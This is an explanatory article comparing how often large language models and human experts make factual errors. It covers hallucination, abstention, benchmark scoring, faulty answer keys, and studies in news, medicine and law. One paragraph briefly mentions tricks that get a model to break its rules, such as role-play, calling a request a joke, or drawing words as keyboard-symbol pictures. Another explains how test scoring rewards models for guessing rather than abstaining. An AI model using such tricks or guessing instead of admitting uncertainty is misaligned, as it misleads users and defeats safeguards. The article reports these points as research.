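# Factual reliability of large language models and human experts

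## Why the pattern of errors matters as well as their number

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write text from a very large body of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them questions they once took to a doctor, a lawyer, a librarian or a newspaper. Many of these questions call for a factual claim, a statement about the world that is true or false whatever anyone prefers, such as the usual dose of a drug, the year a law took effect or who wrote a certain line. Both chatbots and professionals sometimes answer with a factual error, a claim that is false or that misstates what its source says. Researchers study how often these errors occur and whether they fall where the person relying on the answer would think to look.

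### The argument of Schneier and Sanders

In their short essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) argue that a model's mistakes differ from a person's in their "weirdness", not in their frequency or severity.

1. People err in ways that other people can foresee. Their mistakes come at the edge of what they know, and they cluster, so that one slip in calculus makes another likely. Mistakes also grow more common with fatigue and distraction. And people who get calculus wrong will often say "I don't know" when someone asks them about it.
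2. Institutions have grown up around these habits. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers slip when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments after it. Copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts belong to the same family.
3. Language models err differently. Their mistakes come at seemingly random times and spread fairly evenly over subjects, so that a model might be as likely to fail on a calculus question as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The model puts the false statement as confidently as the true one.
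4. Safeguards that fit human mistakes will therefore miss many of the model's, and society needs new ones.

The third premise supports the conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because the safeguards in the second premise work in different ways. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction twice, and an instrument count includes every instrument. These checks do not require predicting where errors will occur, so they should work about as well on errors that could occur anywhere. Rotating dealers helps only if tiredness causes the errors. Appeal courts hear only the cases that somebody brings, so they depend on a losing party suspecting a mistake. The argument has force where checking is selective. Most factual advice is checked selectively, because having to look up every answer would remove most of the benefit of asking.

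Schneier and Sanders concede that some model errors resemble human ones. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's answer, and pollsters see the same effect in people. Models favour the words most common in their training text, guessing "America" even when asked about a more exotic place, much as people favour whatever comes to mind first. Some models retrieve facts better from the beginning and end of a long document than from its middle, perhaps like people. Some of the tricks that get a model to break its own rules also work on people, such as pretending to be someone else or saying that the request is a joke. Other tricks would not fool a person. One group of researchers got dangerous questions past a model by drawing the words as pictures made of keyboard symbols.

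Two of these concessions are in tension with the third premise, because they describe errors that follow a fairly human pattern. If a model favours familiar names, users can expect more errors about obscure places, and if it misses facts in the middle of long documents, they know which pages to reread.

The essay offers two remedies. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily when human raters score a model's responses. Or they could build checks that suit the machine. For example, a user can ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, whereas a human adviser would not tolerate the repetition.

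A post from United Nations University repeats the argument nearly point by point, including the reference to cabbages and goats. In *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) makes a related argument about ability. She observes that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but that this inference fails for current AI, which does excellently on some problems and fails surprisingly on others much like them.

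Schneier and Sanders hedge their claim with "seemingly" and report no sample of questions over which anyone has mapped where a model's mistakes fall. They were also writing in January 2025, about models that developers have since replaced. Their worry may still apply to newer models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. But carrying out a task differs from answering a factual question, so the claim about factual errors needs its own evidence.

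### How a model arrives at an answer

Some of that evidence is hard to understand without knowing roughly how the models are trained. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) give a short account for policymakers in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*. Developers first train the model to predict the next or missing word, using billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. They then train it further on smaller sets of text and adjust it to fit people's preferences and safety requirements.

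To answer a question, a large language model splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers.

The program does not look up facts at any point in this procedure. When it gives a true answer, it does so because the training text made the true continuation likely. The training text ends at some date, so the model has learned nothing about later events. Many chatbots therefore add a web search, in which software finds pages that seem relevant and adds their text to the model's input along with the question. The model still writes its answer token by token, so it can misreport those pages.

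Researchers use the word hallucination for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, including an invented source. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. The three answers, all wrong, were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and the name of an investment fund. An earlier account of the same research, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different dates for his birthday, none of them right.

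Birthdays show why this happens. A model can learn spelling by reading enough text because spelling follows rules, but no rule connects a person to a birthday. If the date is missing from the training text, the model has nothing to infer it from, and 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that after its first stage of training, a model will hallucinate at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. The lower bound holds even if the training text contains no errors. It does not cover the later stages of training, which aim to remove such errors and partly succeed.

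A model can abstain instead of hallucinating, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. Schneier and Sanders count the failure to say "I don't know" among the things that make machine mistakes strange. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this failure to how developers score models. Most popular tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point that an abstention cannot earn. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one that abstains when unsure, and developers select models by such scores. On this account, overconfidence is partly a product of incentives that developers could change. OpenAI even says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

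Schneier and Sanders write mostly about people in general, "most of us" faced with a calculus problem, but someone with a rash or a tenancy dispute consults an expert, so experts are the relevant comparison. An expert here is a person whose training and regular work lie in the field of the question and who answers in that capacity. A pharmacist is an expert on drug interactions but a layperson on inheritance tax. The distinction matters because the first premise rests on what happens at the edge of a person's knowledge, while an expert's clients mostly ask about things well within the expert's knowledge. Ordinary experience of other people's calculus cannot show whether a doctor's errors on medical questions still cluster and still come with an admission of doubt.

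### Two advisers with the same error rate

But a hypothetical case shows how much the pattern would matter if Schneier and Sanders are right about it. Two advisers each answer 1,000 factual questions and get 100 wrong. Their client has time to check 200 answers against a dependable source and, for simplicity, catches every error in the answers she checks.

Adviser A makes 90 of its 100 errors on 200 questions that anyone could recognise as hard. The client checks those 200 answers and finds the 90 errors, which leaves 10 among the other 800. Adviser B's 100 errors are spread evenly across all 1,000 questions, and nothing about a question marks it as risky. Whichever 200 answers the client checks, she can expect to find about 20 errors and miss about 80. A random draw of 200 will usually contain between 12 and 28 errors.

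| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors found by checking 200 answers | 90 | about 20 |
| Errors left in the other 800 | 10 | about 80 |
| Error rate among the unchecked answers | 1.25% | about 10% |
| Answers to check before only 10 errors remain | 200 | about 900 |

A test that reported only accuracy would give both advisers 90%. Rabanser and colleagues criticize the usual tests of AI agents for not distinguishing an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They take their standard from aviation, nuclear power and car making, and prefer a system whose failures people can predict to one that rarely fails but does so without warning.

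The arithmetic supports a weaker version of that claim. For Adviser B to leave only 10 errors after the same 200 checks, it would have to start with 12 or 13 errors in 1,000 instead of 100. The pattern of Adviser A's errors therefore makes up for having about eight times as many. But an adviser with 10 evenly scattered errors in 1,000 would leave the client as well off with no checking as Adviser A does after 200 checks. The number of errors still matters, and a machine that erred at random could be the better adviser if it made few enough errors.

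The example also assumes that the client can recognise the hard questions before she knows the answers, and that she has a source that settles them. It counts all errors equally, though in practice one of Adviser A's remaining 10 might be a wrong dose that harms someone. Schneier and Sanders place people near A and models near B, but the two advisers are extremes, and a real person or model could fall anywhere between them.

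### What "random" can mean

Much of the argument depends on the word "random", which covers several properties. An adviser can have one without the others, and each requires a different defence.

Asking a question again helps against an error only when the wrong answer changes from one asking to the next. The remedy of repeated questions that Schneier and Sanders propose depends on this. A printed drug handbook with a wrong dose on one page gives the same wrong dose to everyone who opens it. The book is consistent, but a reader can't guess which page has the misprint, and checking the same page again won't reveal it.

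Whether someone can foresee an error from the question is separate from whether the answer changes when the question is repeated. An adviser might give a different answer every time to questions about obscure villages and the same correct answer every time to questions about capital cities. The client can't predict any single reply about a village, but knows that replies about villages are unreliable.

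People also commonly take a good answer to a difficult question as a sign that answers to easier, related questions will be reliable, and they have some reason to when the answers come from a person. Mitchell claims that this inference fails for AI. Schneier and Sanders make the same point when they say that a model may understand what makes a product profitable, but its user must still make sure it will not forget what money is.

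Finally, a client can sometimes use an adviser's confidence to decide which answers to check. Suppose Adviser B's errors are spread evenly over every subject, but B hesitates on 200 of its answers, and 90 of its 100 errors are among them. If the client checks those 200 answers, 10 errors remain in the other 800, the same as with Adviser A.

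## What an error rate counts

The two hypothetical advisers answered every question, and each answer was either right or wrong. Real advisers decline some questions and answer others at length, sometimes making a dozen or more factual claims in one reply. An error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by a total that the tester chooses. The tester can divide by all the questions asked or only by those the adviser attempted. With long replies, the tester can count individual claims, or count whole replies and mark a reply wrong if it contains any error. For one current model, the choice of total changes the error rate from 12% to 57%.

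### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test by the company Artificial Analysis that measures how many difficult facts a model can recall and whether it abstains when it can't. An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. Each question has one short, exact answer. The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. The model has no web search and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

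A second model then sorts the replies into four groups. One question requires the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

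Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partially correct ones, i for incorrect ones and a for abstentions. Artificial Analysis reports three measures:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- AA hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The AA hallucination rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly.

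The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026. Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000 by removing those that had become too easy and those it had published. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

### One model, several error rates

As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page has Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The other rates follow from these two numbers. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of all answers were wrong. That leaves about 9% that the model declined or answered partially. Of the 21% that were not correct, 12 points were wrong answers, which gives an AA hallucination rate of about 57%. (The published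 figures are rounded, so the exact rate could lie anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

Fable gave wrong answers to about 13% of the questions it attempted (12 out of 91). This assumes that the 9% counted as partial answers or abstentions were all abstentions. If they were all partial answers, the figure would be 12%. The AA hallucination rate is the same either way.

About one in eight of Fable's attempted answers to these difficult questions was false, but someone who reads that its "hallucination rate" is 57% could easily conclude that most of what it says is false.

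Google's Gemini 4 models decline to answer far more often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives figures for Carbon, its predecessor Argon, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the published scores along with rates calculated from them, again ignoring partial answers.

| | Fable 5.2 (max) | Opus 5.5 (max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Gemini 4 Argon (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
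| Correct, of all questions | 79% | about 65% | 58% | 48% |
| Wrong, of all questions | about 12% | about 17% | about 4.5% | about 2% |
| Declined, of all questions | about 9% | about 17% | about 37.5% | about 50% |
| Wrong, of attempted questions | about 13% | about 21% | about 7% | about 4% |
| AA hallucination rate | about 57% | 50% | 11% | 4% |
| Net score | 67 | 48 | 54 | 46 |

The words in brackets are the models' reasoning settings, which affect the results. Carbon's AA hallucination rate falls from 11% to 4% at its medium setting.

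Opus 5.5 has a lower AA hallucination rate than Fable 5.2 but gives more wrong answers, because there are more questions it cannot answer correctly. A starker example comes from the original test of November 2025, in which Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest AA hallucination rate of any model, 26%, and GPT-5 at its high setting had 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, compared with 39% for GPT-5. Leaving partial answers aside, the two models were wrong about equally often on the questions they attempted, at about 58% for Haiku and 56% for GPT-5.

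A model can also have a low AA hallucination rate without knowing much. The third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues note that this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Only three of those models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8. Fable's net score of 67 on a harder set of questions is therefore a large improvement in one year.

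### Who should prefer which model

Over 1,000 questions like these, Fable gives about 310 more right answers than Argon and about 100 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. The net score weighs right and wrong answers equally, so Fable comes first. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might penalise a wrong answer by only half a point, but for someone asking about drug doses even a full point is probably too little.

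A law student trying to recall the name of a case would do well with Fable, since she will look the case up anyway and a wrong name would waste only a few minutes. A carer who intends to act on the answer, and can call a pharmacist whenever the model declines to answer, would do better with Argon. Without a pharmacist to call, the choice is harder, because Argon declines about half the questions.

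Each model chose which questions to attempt, so their error rates on attempted questions aren't directly comparable. Argon's 4% covers about half the test, and Fable's 13% covers about nine-tenths of it. Fable may have done just as well as Argon on the questions Argon attempted, and made most of its errors on the ones Argon declined. To find out, a tester would have to compare the two models on the same questions.

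### From single claims to whole answers

Every answer in AA-Omniscience is a single claim, but chatbots usually write paragraphs. FActScore is one way to score paragraphs. It breaks a text into single claims and checks each against a reference source (*Response drift across frontier large language models*, 2026). This gives an error rate per claim, which can sound reassuringly low.

Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are false and each of its answers contains 20 claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims in an answer are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of answers contain at least one error.

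Independence is a strong assumption. A model that confuses two people of the same name will get the birthplace, the career and the date of death wrong together. The average stays at 0.4 errors per answer however the errors are distributed, but the share of answers containing an error depends on how the errors cluster. That share would be 40% if no answer contained more than one error, 10% if errors always came in groups of four within one answer, and 2% if each answer were either entirely true or entirely false. A rate of 2% per claim is compatible with all three, so finding out how many answers contain an error requires counting the faulty answers directly.

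Small error rates add up quickly in long reports with many references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) counts how many of the web addresses in such reports never existed. OpenAI's deep research agent, a system that searches the web repeatedly before writing a report, cited about 41 addresses per report and invented 3.5% of them, or between one and two per report on average. If errors were independent, about 77% of its reports would have had at least one. Google's equivalent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited about 113 addresses per report and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. Both are older systems, but the same calculation applies to newer ones.

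Some testers grade each answer as a whole. In the programming part of *HalluHard* (2026), a test of multi-turn conversations, an entire response counts as a hallucination if it contains a single invented installation step, import or function call. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule in Harvey LAB-AA, in which models draft legal documents from a case file. A draft with one material hallucination scores zero, however good the rest is. This rule suits a lawyer who has to sign the document, but it would be a poor guide for someone who wants three facts from a long answer and can ignore the others. It also gives a draft with one material hallucination the same score as a draft with thirty.

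### What the test leaves out

Jackson and colleagues wanted AA-Omniscience's questions to be ones that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Fable's 12% therefore doesn't show how often it errs on easier questions, such as the capital of Peru or the usual dose of paracetamol, where it should do much better. The questions are all in English and many come from American and British sources, so the figures may be too favourable for people asking about other places or in other languages.

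The grading rules also affect the result. In one example given to the grader, the question is which version of a software library introduced a feature. The right answer is "1.5.0", and the grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect, though few programmers would call that a hallucination. Another rule works in the model's favour. A model may write that it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader counts this as an abstention, although the right answer is Ginet and a reader might well remember Goldman instead.

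The test uses short answers, which leave little room for omission, one of the more common ways advice goes wrong. A reply that lists a drug's benefits but leaves out its one dangerous interaction may contain no false claim. The test also gives every error the same weight, so the wrong county in an old Arkansas farm case counts as much as a wrong fact about an artery. Harvey LAB-AA does somewhat better on both points. Its graders check each draft against a list of 44 to 90 requirements, which exposes omissions, and they separate material hallucinations from minor ones. But the hallucination check only compares the draft with the case file, so it does not test whether the draft gets the law right.

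The absence of web search is probably the largest difference from ordinary use. A search engine can supply many of the obscure facts that a model lacks, but choosing the right search terms also takes some knowledge. The announcement of the original test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about "MCP" that clearly concerns the Model Context Protocol, a software standard. A model that didn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

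Evidence from a related task suggests that search helps some models much more than others. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which five Qwen3 models found and corrected hallucinations in text, with and without search results. Search consistently improved their performance and made them uncertain less often. The stronger models gained only a little. The weaker ones gained more but could still do worse with search than the best models did without it, partly because the results were sometimes incomplete or irrelevant and weaker models struggled to use them.

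Finding errors in a text is different from answering a question, so these results don't give a figure to subtract from Fable's 12%. They do make it unlikely that one correction would fit every model. Search can also introduce new errors, since the model can misreport a page or cite one that doesn't exist. The invented web addresses described above all came from systems with search turned on.

### Errors in the answer key

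A measured error rate also includes the tester's mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses a point. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happens in fifteen popular tests, mostly of arithmetic, logic and reading comprehension. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model appeared to get wrong. They then corrected wrong keys, removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and called the cleaned versions "platinum benchmarks".

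Some of the faults were obvious. One arithmetic problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the answer key gave 2. A reading test included the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" because someone had changed "is" to "isn't" to make the question unanswerable.

On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the test, so faulty questions and answer keys had caused 77% of the apparent errors. The share was 48% on GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and 82% on the reading test SQuAD2.0, but only 5% on a set of high-school mathematics questions and 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to. Faulty questions and answer keys caused more than half of the apparent errors on 8 of the 14 tests where this comparison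 was possible.

The models still made errors of their own after the cleaning. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks whether "it" means the pen or the coffee. Most models wrongly chose the pen. The models dated from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the example shows why a tester can't dismiss the last few errors on an old test as noise.

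Vendrow and colleagues inspected only the questions where some model disagreed with the answer key, so they would have missed any wrong answer in the key that every model also gave. These errors make models look more accurate than they are.

These percentages come mainly from tests of reasoning and reading, and they don't carry over directly to tests of factual recall. Factual recall tests also have faults, however. The October revision of AA-Omniscience corrected ambiguous or wrong questions, and in the same month Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, with a refined version of 1,000.

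Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions and a model answers all of those correctly. If the model's measured error rate is 50%, its true rate is 47%, which is a relatively small difference. If its measured rate is 5%, its true rate is 2%, and more than half of its apparent errors are mistakes in the key.

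## Error rates of models and professionals on comparable work

A model that gets 10% of questions wrong is a good adviser if a professional would get 20% of them wrong, but not if the professional would get only 2% wrong. The fairest way to compare them is to give both the same questions and have the same people mark all the answers without knowing who wrote which. Researchers have come close to this in medicine and law. The main studies of news measured journalists and chatbots separately, with methods too different to rank them.

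### Newspapers and news chatbots

Researchers usually measure a newspaper's accuracy by sending published stories to people named in them and asking what is wrong. Mitchell Charnley did this first, in Minneapolis in 1936, and Scott Maier ran a much larger survey for *Accuracy Matters* (2005). Maier sent out 4,800 stories from 14 American dailies and got 3,287 back, according to Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl's *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (2012). Respondents found errors in 61% of the stories. In 48% they found a hard factual error, such as a misquotation, a wrong number or a misspelt name. In another 13% they objected only to matters of judgement, such as what the reporter had overemphasised or left out. Seven earlier surveys had found error rates between 41% and 60%, according to a table of Maier's that Jonathan Stray reprints.

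People aren't neutral judges of news stories about themselves. Porlezza and colleagues cite research in which reporters often stood by stories that their sources called wrong, and in which sources were more lenient with reporters they knew. But the high error rate doesn't seem to depend on oversensitive sources. A team in Ireland checked 54 newspaper items itself in 2009 and found errors in 29.

Readers rarely hear about these errors. Slate describes a later paper in which Maier looked for published corrections in ten newspapers. Sources had found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories (under 2%). Of the 130 sources who said they had asked for a correction, only four got one. Most of the errors were small, such as a wrong age or job title, but counting only published corrections would have underestimated the number of flawed stories about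 fiftyfold.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of chatbots on news, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model, and the EBU lists theirs only as the default.

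Journalists marked 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Including minor issues, the figure was 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. This was largely because of Gemini, whose rate was 72%. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and the rate hardly differed among the four products. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died.

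The chatbots' 20% and the newspapers' 48% are based on different standards of error, so they don't show that chatbots are more accurate. Maier's sources could report any misspelt name, while the 20% includes only problems that a journalist considered significant. Counting only serious errors could put the newspapers' rate below the chatbots'. In another part of the Irish research, 3.4% of the 134 sources who replied rated the errors they had found as serious or very serious.

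The judges also had different interests. Maier's sources were assessing stories about themselves. The EBU's raters work for broadcasters that compete with chatbots for an audience, and the EBU's report opens with demands on AI companies. A newspaper story may also contain more claims than a chatbot's reply, and so more chances for error.

The biggest difference is that a reporter has to find out what happened, whereas a chatbot with web search mostly rewords what reporters have published and can add its own errors to theirs. If a newspaper gets a death toll wrong and a chatbot repeats the figure with a correct link, a rater may find no error in the chatbot's answer.

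Both studies counted faulty quotations. Sources found misquotations in 21% of American stories, and journalists found significant faults in the quotations of 12% of the chatbot answers that contained any. These figures measure different things. A source knows what she said to the reporter, but the journalists compared the chatbot's quotation with the cited article, so a chatbot's accurate copy of a newspaper's misquotation would not be marked as faulty.

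The chatbot figures are also out of date. The BBC ran a similar test in December 2024, and six months later the share of its answers with a significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37%. The share with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%, but a drop of that size could be due to chance, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the BBC used paid versions of three of the four products in the first round and free versions in the second. GPT-4o is now several generations old.

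### Medicine

In April 2026, *BMJ Open* published a study by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in which half of the chatbot answers to medical questions were "problematic". According to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), the researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, using the versions public in February 2025. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm. They rated 30% of answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

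No doctors answered the questions, so the 50% can't be compared with a doctors' error rate. It also isn't a typical error rate for chatbots, because the researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common, such as stem cells and athletic performance, and worded the questions to push the models towards bad advice. They acknowledge that these choices may have overstated the problem.

*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises a study by Draelos and colleagues that used questions from patients seeking advice. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o. These are also older models.

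#### Diagnosis in an emergency department

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training) on the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians each listed the likely diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit, using the records as they stood at that point. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

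| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| When the emergency physician saw the patient | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model o1 had its largest advantage at triage, when the least information was available. It diagnosed 51 patients correctly, and the better physician diagnosed 42. By admission, the gap had shrunk to two patients.

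This is a close match, but on a small scale. The two physicians differed from each other by five to nine points, so another pair might have widened or closed the gap. The two scorers gave the same score only 54% of the time. Everyone worked from text, though an emergency doctor can also see how ill the patient looks. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors mainly decide who needs treatment first and where each patient should go, and that naming the disease is often secondary.

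The study also included several experiments on written cases, most of which compared o1-preview, an early version of o1, with doctors' scores from previous studies. On five cases about how to manage a patient, the model's median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources. On six diagnostic cases it scored 97% against 74%, but with so few cases that gap could have been chance. The model also did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss than physicians did. A first version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), appeared in December 2024, so the model is at least that old.

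#### Advice on what to do next

A correct diagnosis can still come with bad advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested the advice, and they have since added a study of practising doctors. They used 100 cases in ten specialties, drawn from real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist about a patient, with details changed to protect privacy. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An error could be recommending a harmful action or omitting a needed one, and it counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe.

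In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt reasonable and planned the infusion.

Twenty language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Recommending nothing would have produced such an error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *IatroBench* (2026), a separate test of six models, had a similar result. On the test's harm scale, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful recommendations.

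In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians from across the United States wrote plans for the same cases, six each. They worked on two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they chose. They scored higher with access to AI, but still below the leading models working alone.

The physicians might have lost marks either for bad advice or for brevity, because the main score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of an answer's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of all appropriate actions that the answer included. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and severe items carry 24 times the weight of mild ones.

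Suppose a case has eight appropriate actions of equal weight. A doctor recommends four of them and nothing else, which gives a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and a score of 67%. A model recommends seven of them plus three inappropriate ones. Its precision is 70% and its recall 87.5%, so its score is 78%, higher than the doctor's even though only the model recommended inappropriate actions.

Busy doctors writing to colleagues leave out what the colleagues already know, and this habit may have lowered the physicians' score, though the published score doesn't show by how much. Wu and colleagues gave physicians and models nearly identical instructions, which asked for completeness. But they concede that their automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and that generalists may not see all the counselling and follow-up as their job.

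The physicians were also working outside their own specialties. Every case began with a generalist who didn't know what to do and asked a specialist, and specialists wrote the answer key. The result is strong evidence that current models give fuller advice than generalists on such questions, but it doesn't show how a model would compare with a cardiologist on a cardiology case.

#### Diagnostic error in practice

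These tests don't measure how often doctors make errors in practice. The two Boston physicians missed about half the diagnoses at triage, but a doctor who is unsure at triage can examine the patient, order tests and revise the diagnosis the next day.

*Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care* (Auerbach et al., 2024) provides a baseline for diagnostic error in hospitals. Physicians reviewed the records of 2,428 such patients in American hospitals and found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23%. The rate for all hospital patients is presumably lower, since everyone in this sample had died or needed intensive care.

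In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker and colleagues (2024) pooled earlier studies to estimate how often doctors miss or delay the diagnosis of dangerous diseases across all clinical settings. The overall rate was about 11%, ranging from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62% for spinal abscesses.

Both rates are well above zero, so a model doesn't need to be perfect to be useful. But neither can be compared directly with the 2.9% to 24.6% for AI systems, because Auerbach and colleagues counted wrong or late diagnoses in patients who had received days of care, while Wu and colleagues counted potentially harmful gaps in a single written reply. Wu and colleagues also warn against reading their figures as rates of real clinical events.

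### Law

The *VLAIR* report on legal research, published in October 2025 by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared lawyers and AI tools on the same questions. Large law firms supplied 200 questions on American law with model answers, and one question was later removed because of a mistake in its wording. In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. The report names the ChatGPT subscription (Team) but not the model. Lawyers from an American firm had two weeks to answer the questions and could use any resources except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing their source.

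The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy counted for half of the mark, citing the right authorities for 40% and presentation for 10%. According to Xira, on accuracy alone the lawyers scored 71%, ChatGPT scored 80% and the specialised products scored within a point of ChatGPT.

An accuracy score of 71% doesn't mean that the lawyers were wrong 29% of the time. Markers gave each answer up to three points:

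- 3 for a correct answer with at most minor omissions
- 2 for the right conclusion with small errors or gaps
- 1 for a substantively correct answer with flaws serious enough to make it unreliable
- 0 for a wrong answer or none

A lawyer who always reached the right conclusion but always left something out would score 67%, lower than the 80% for a lawyer who answered 80% of the questions perfectly and got the rest wrong. Most clients would probably prefer the lawyer who scored 67%.

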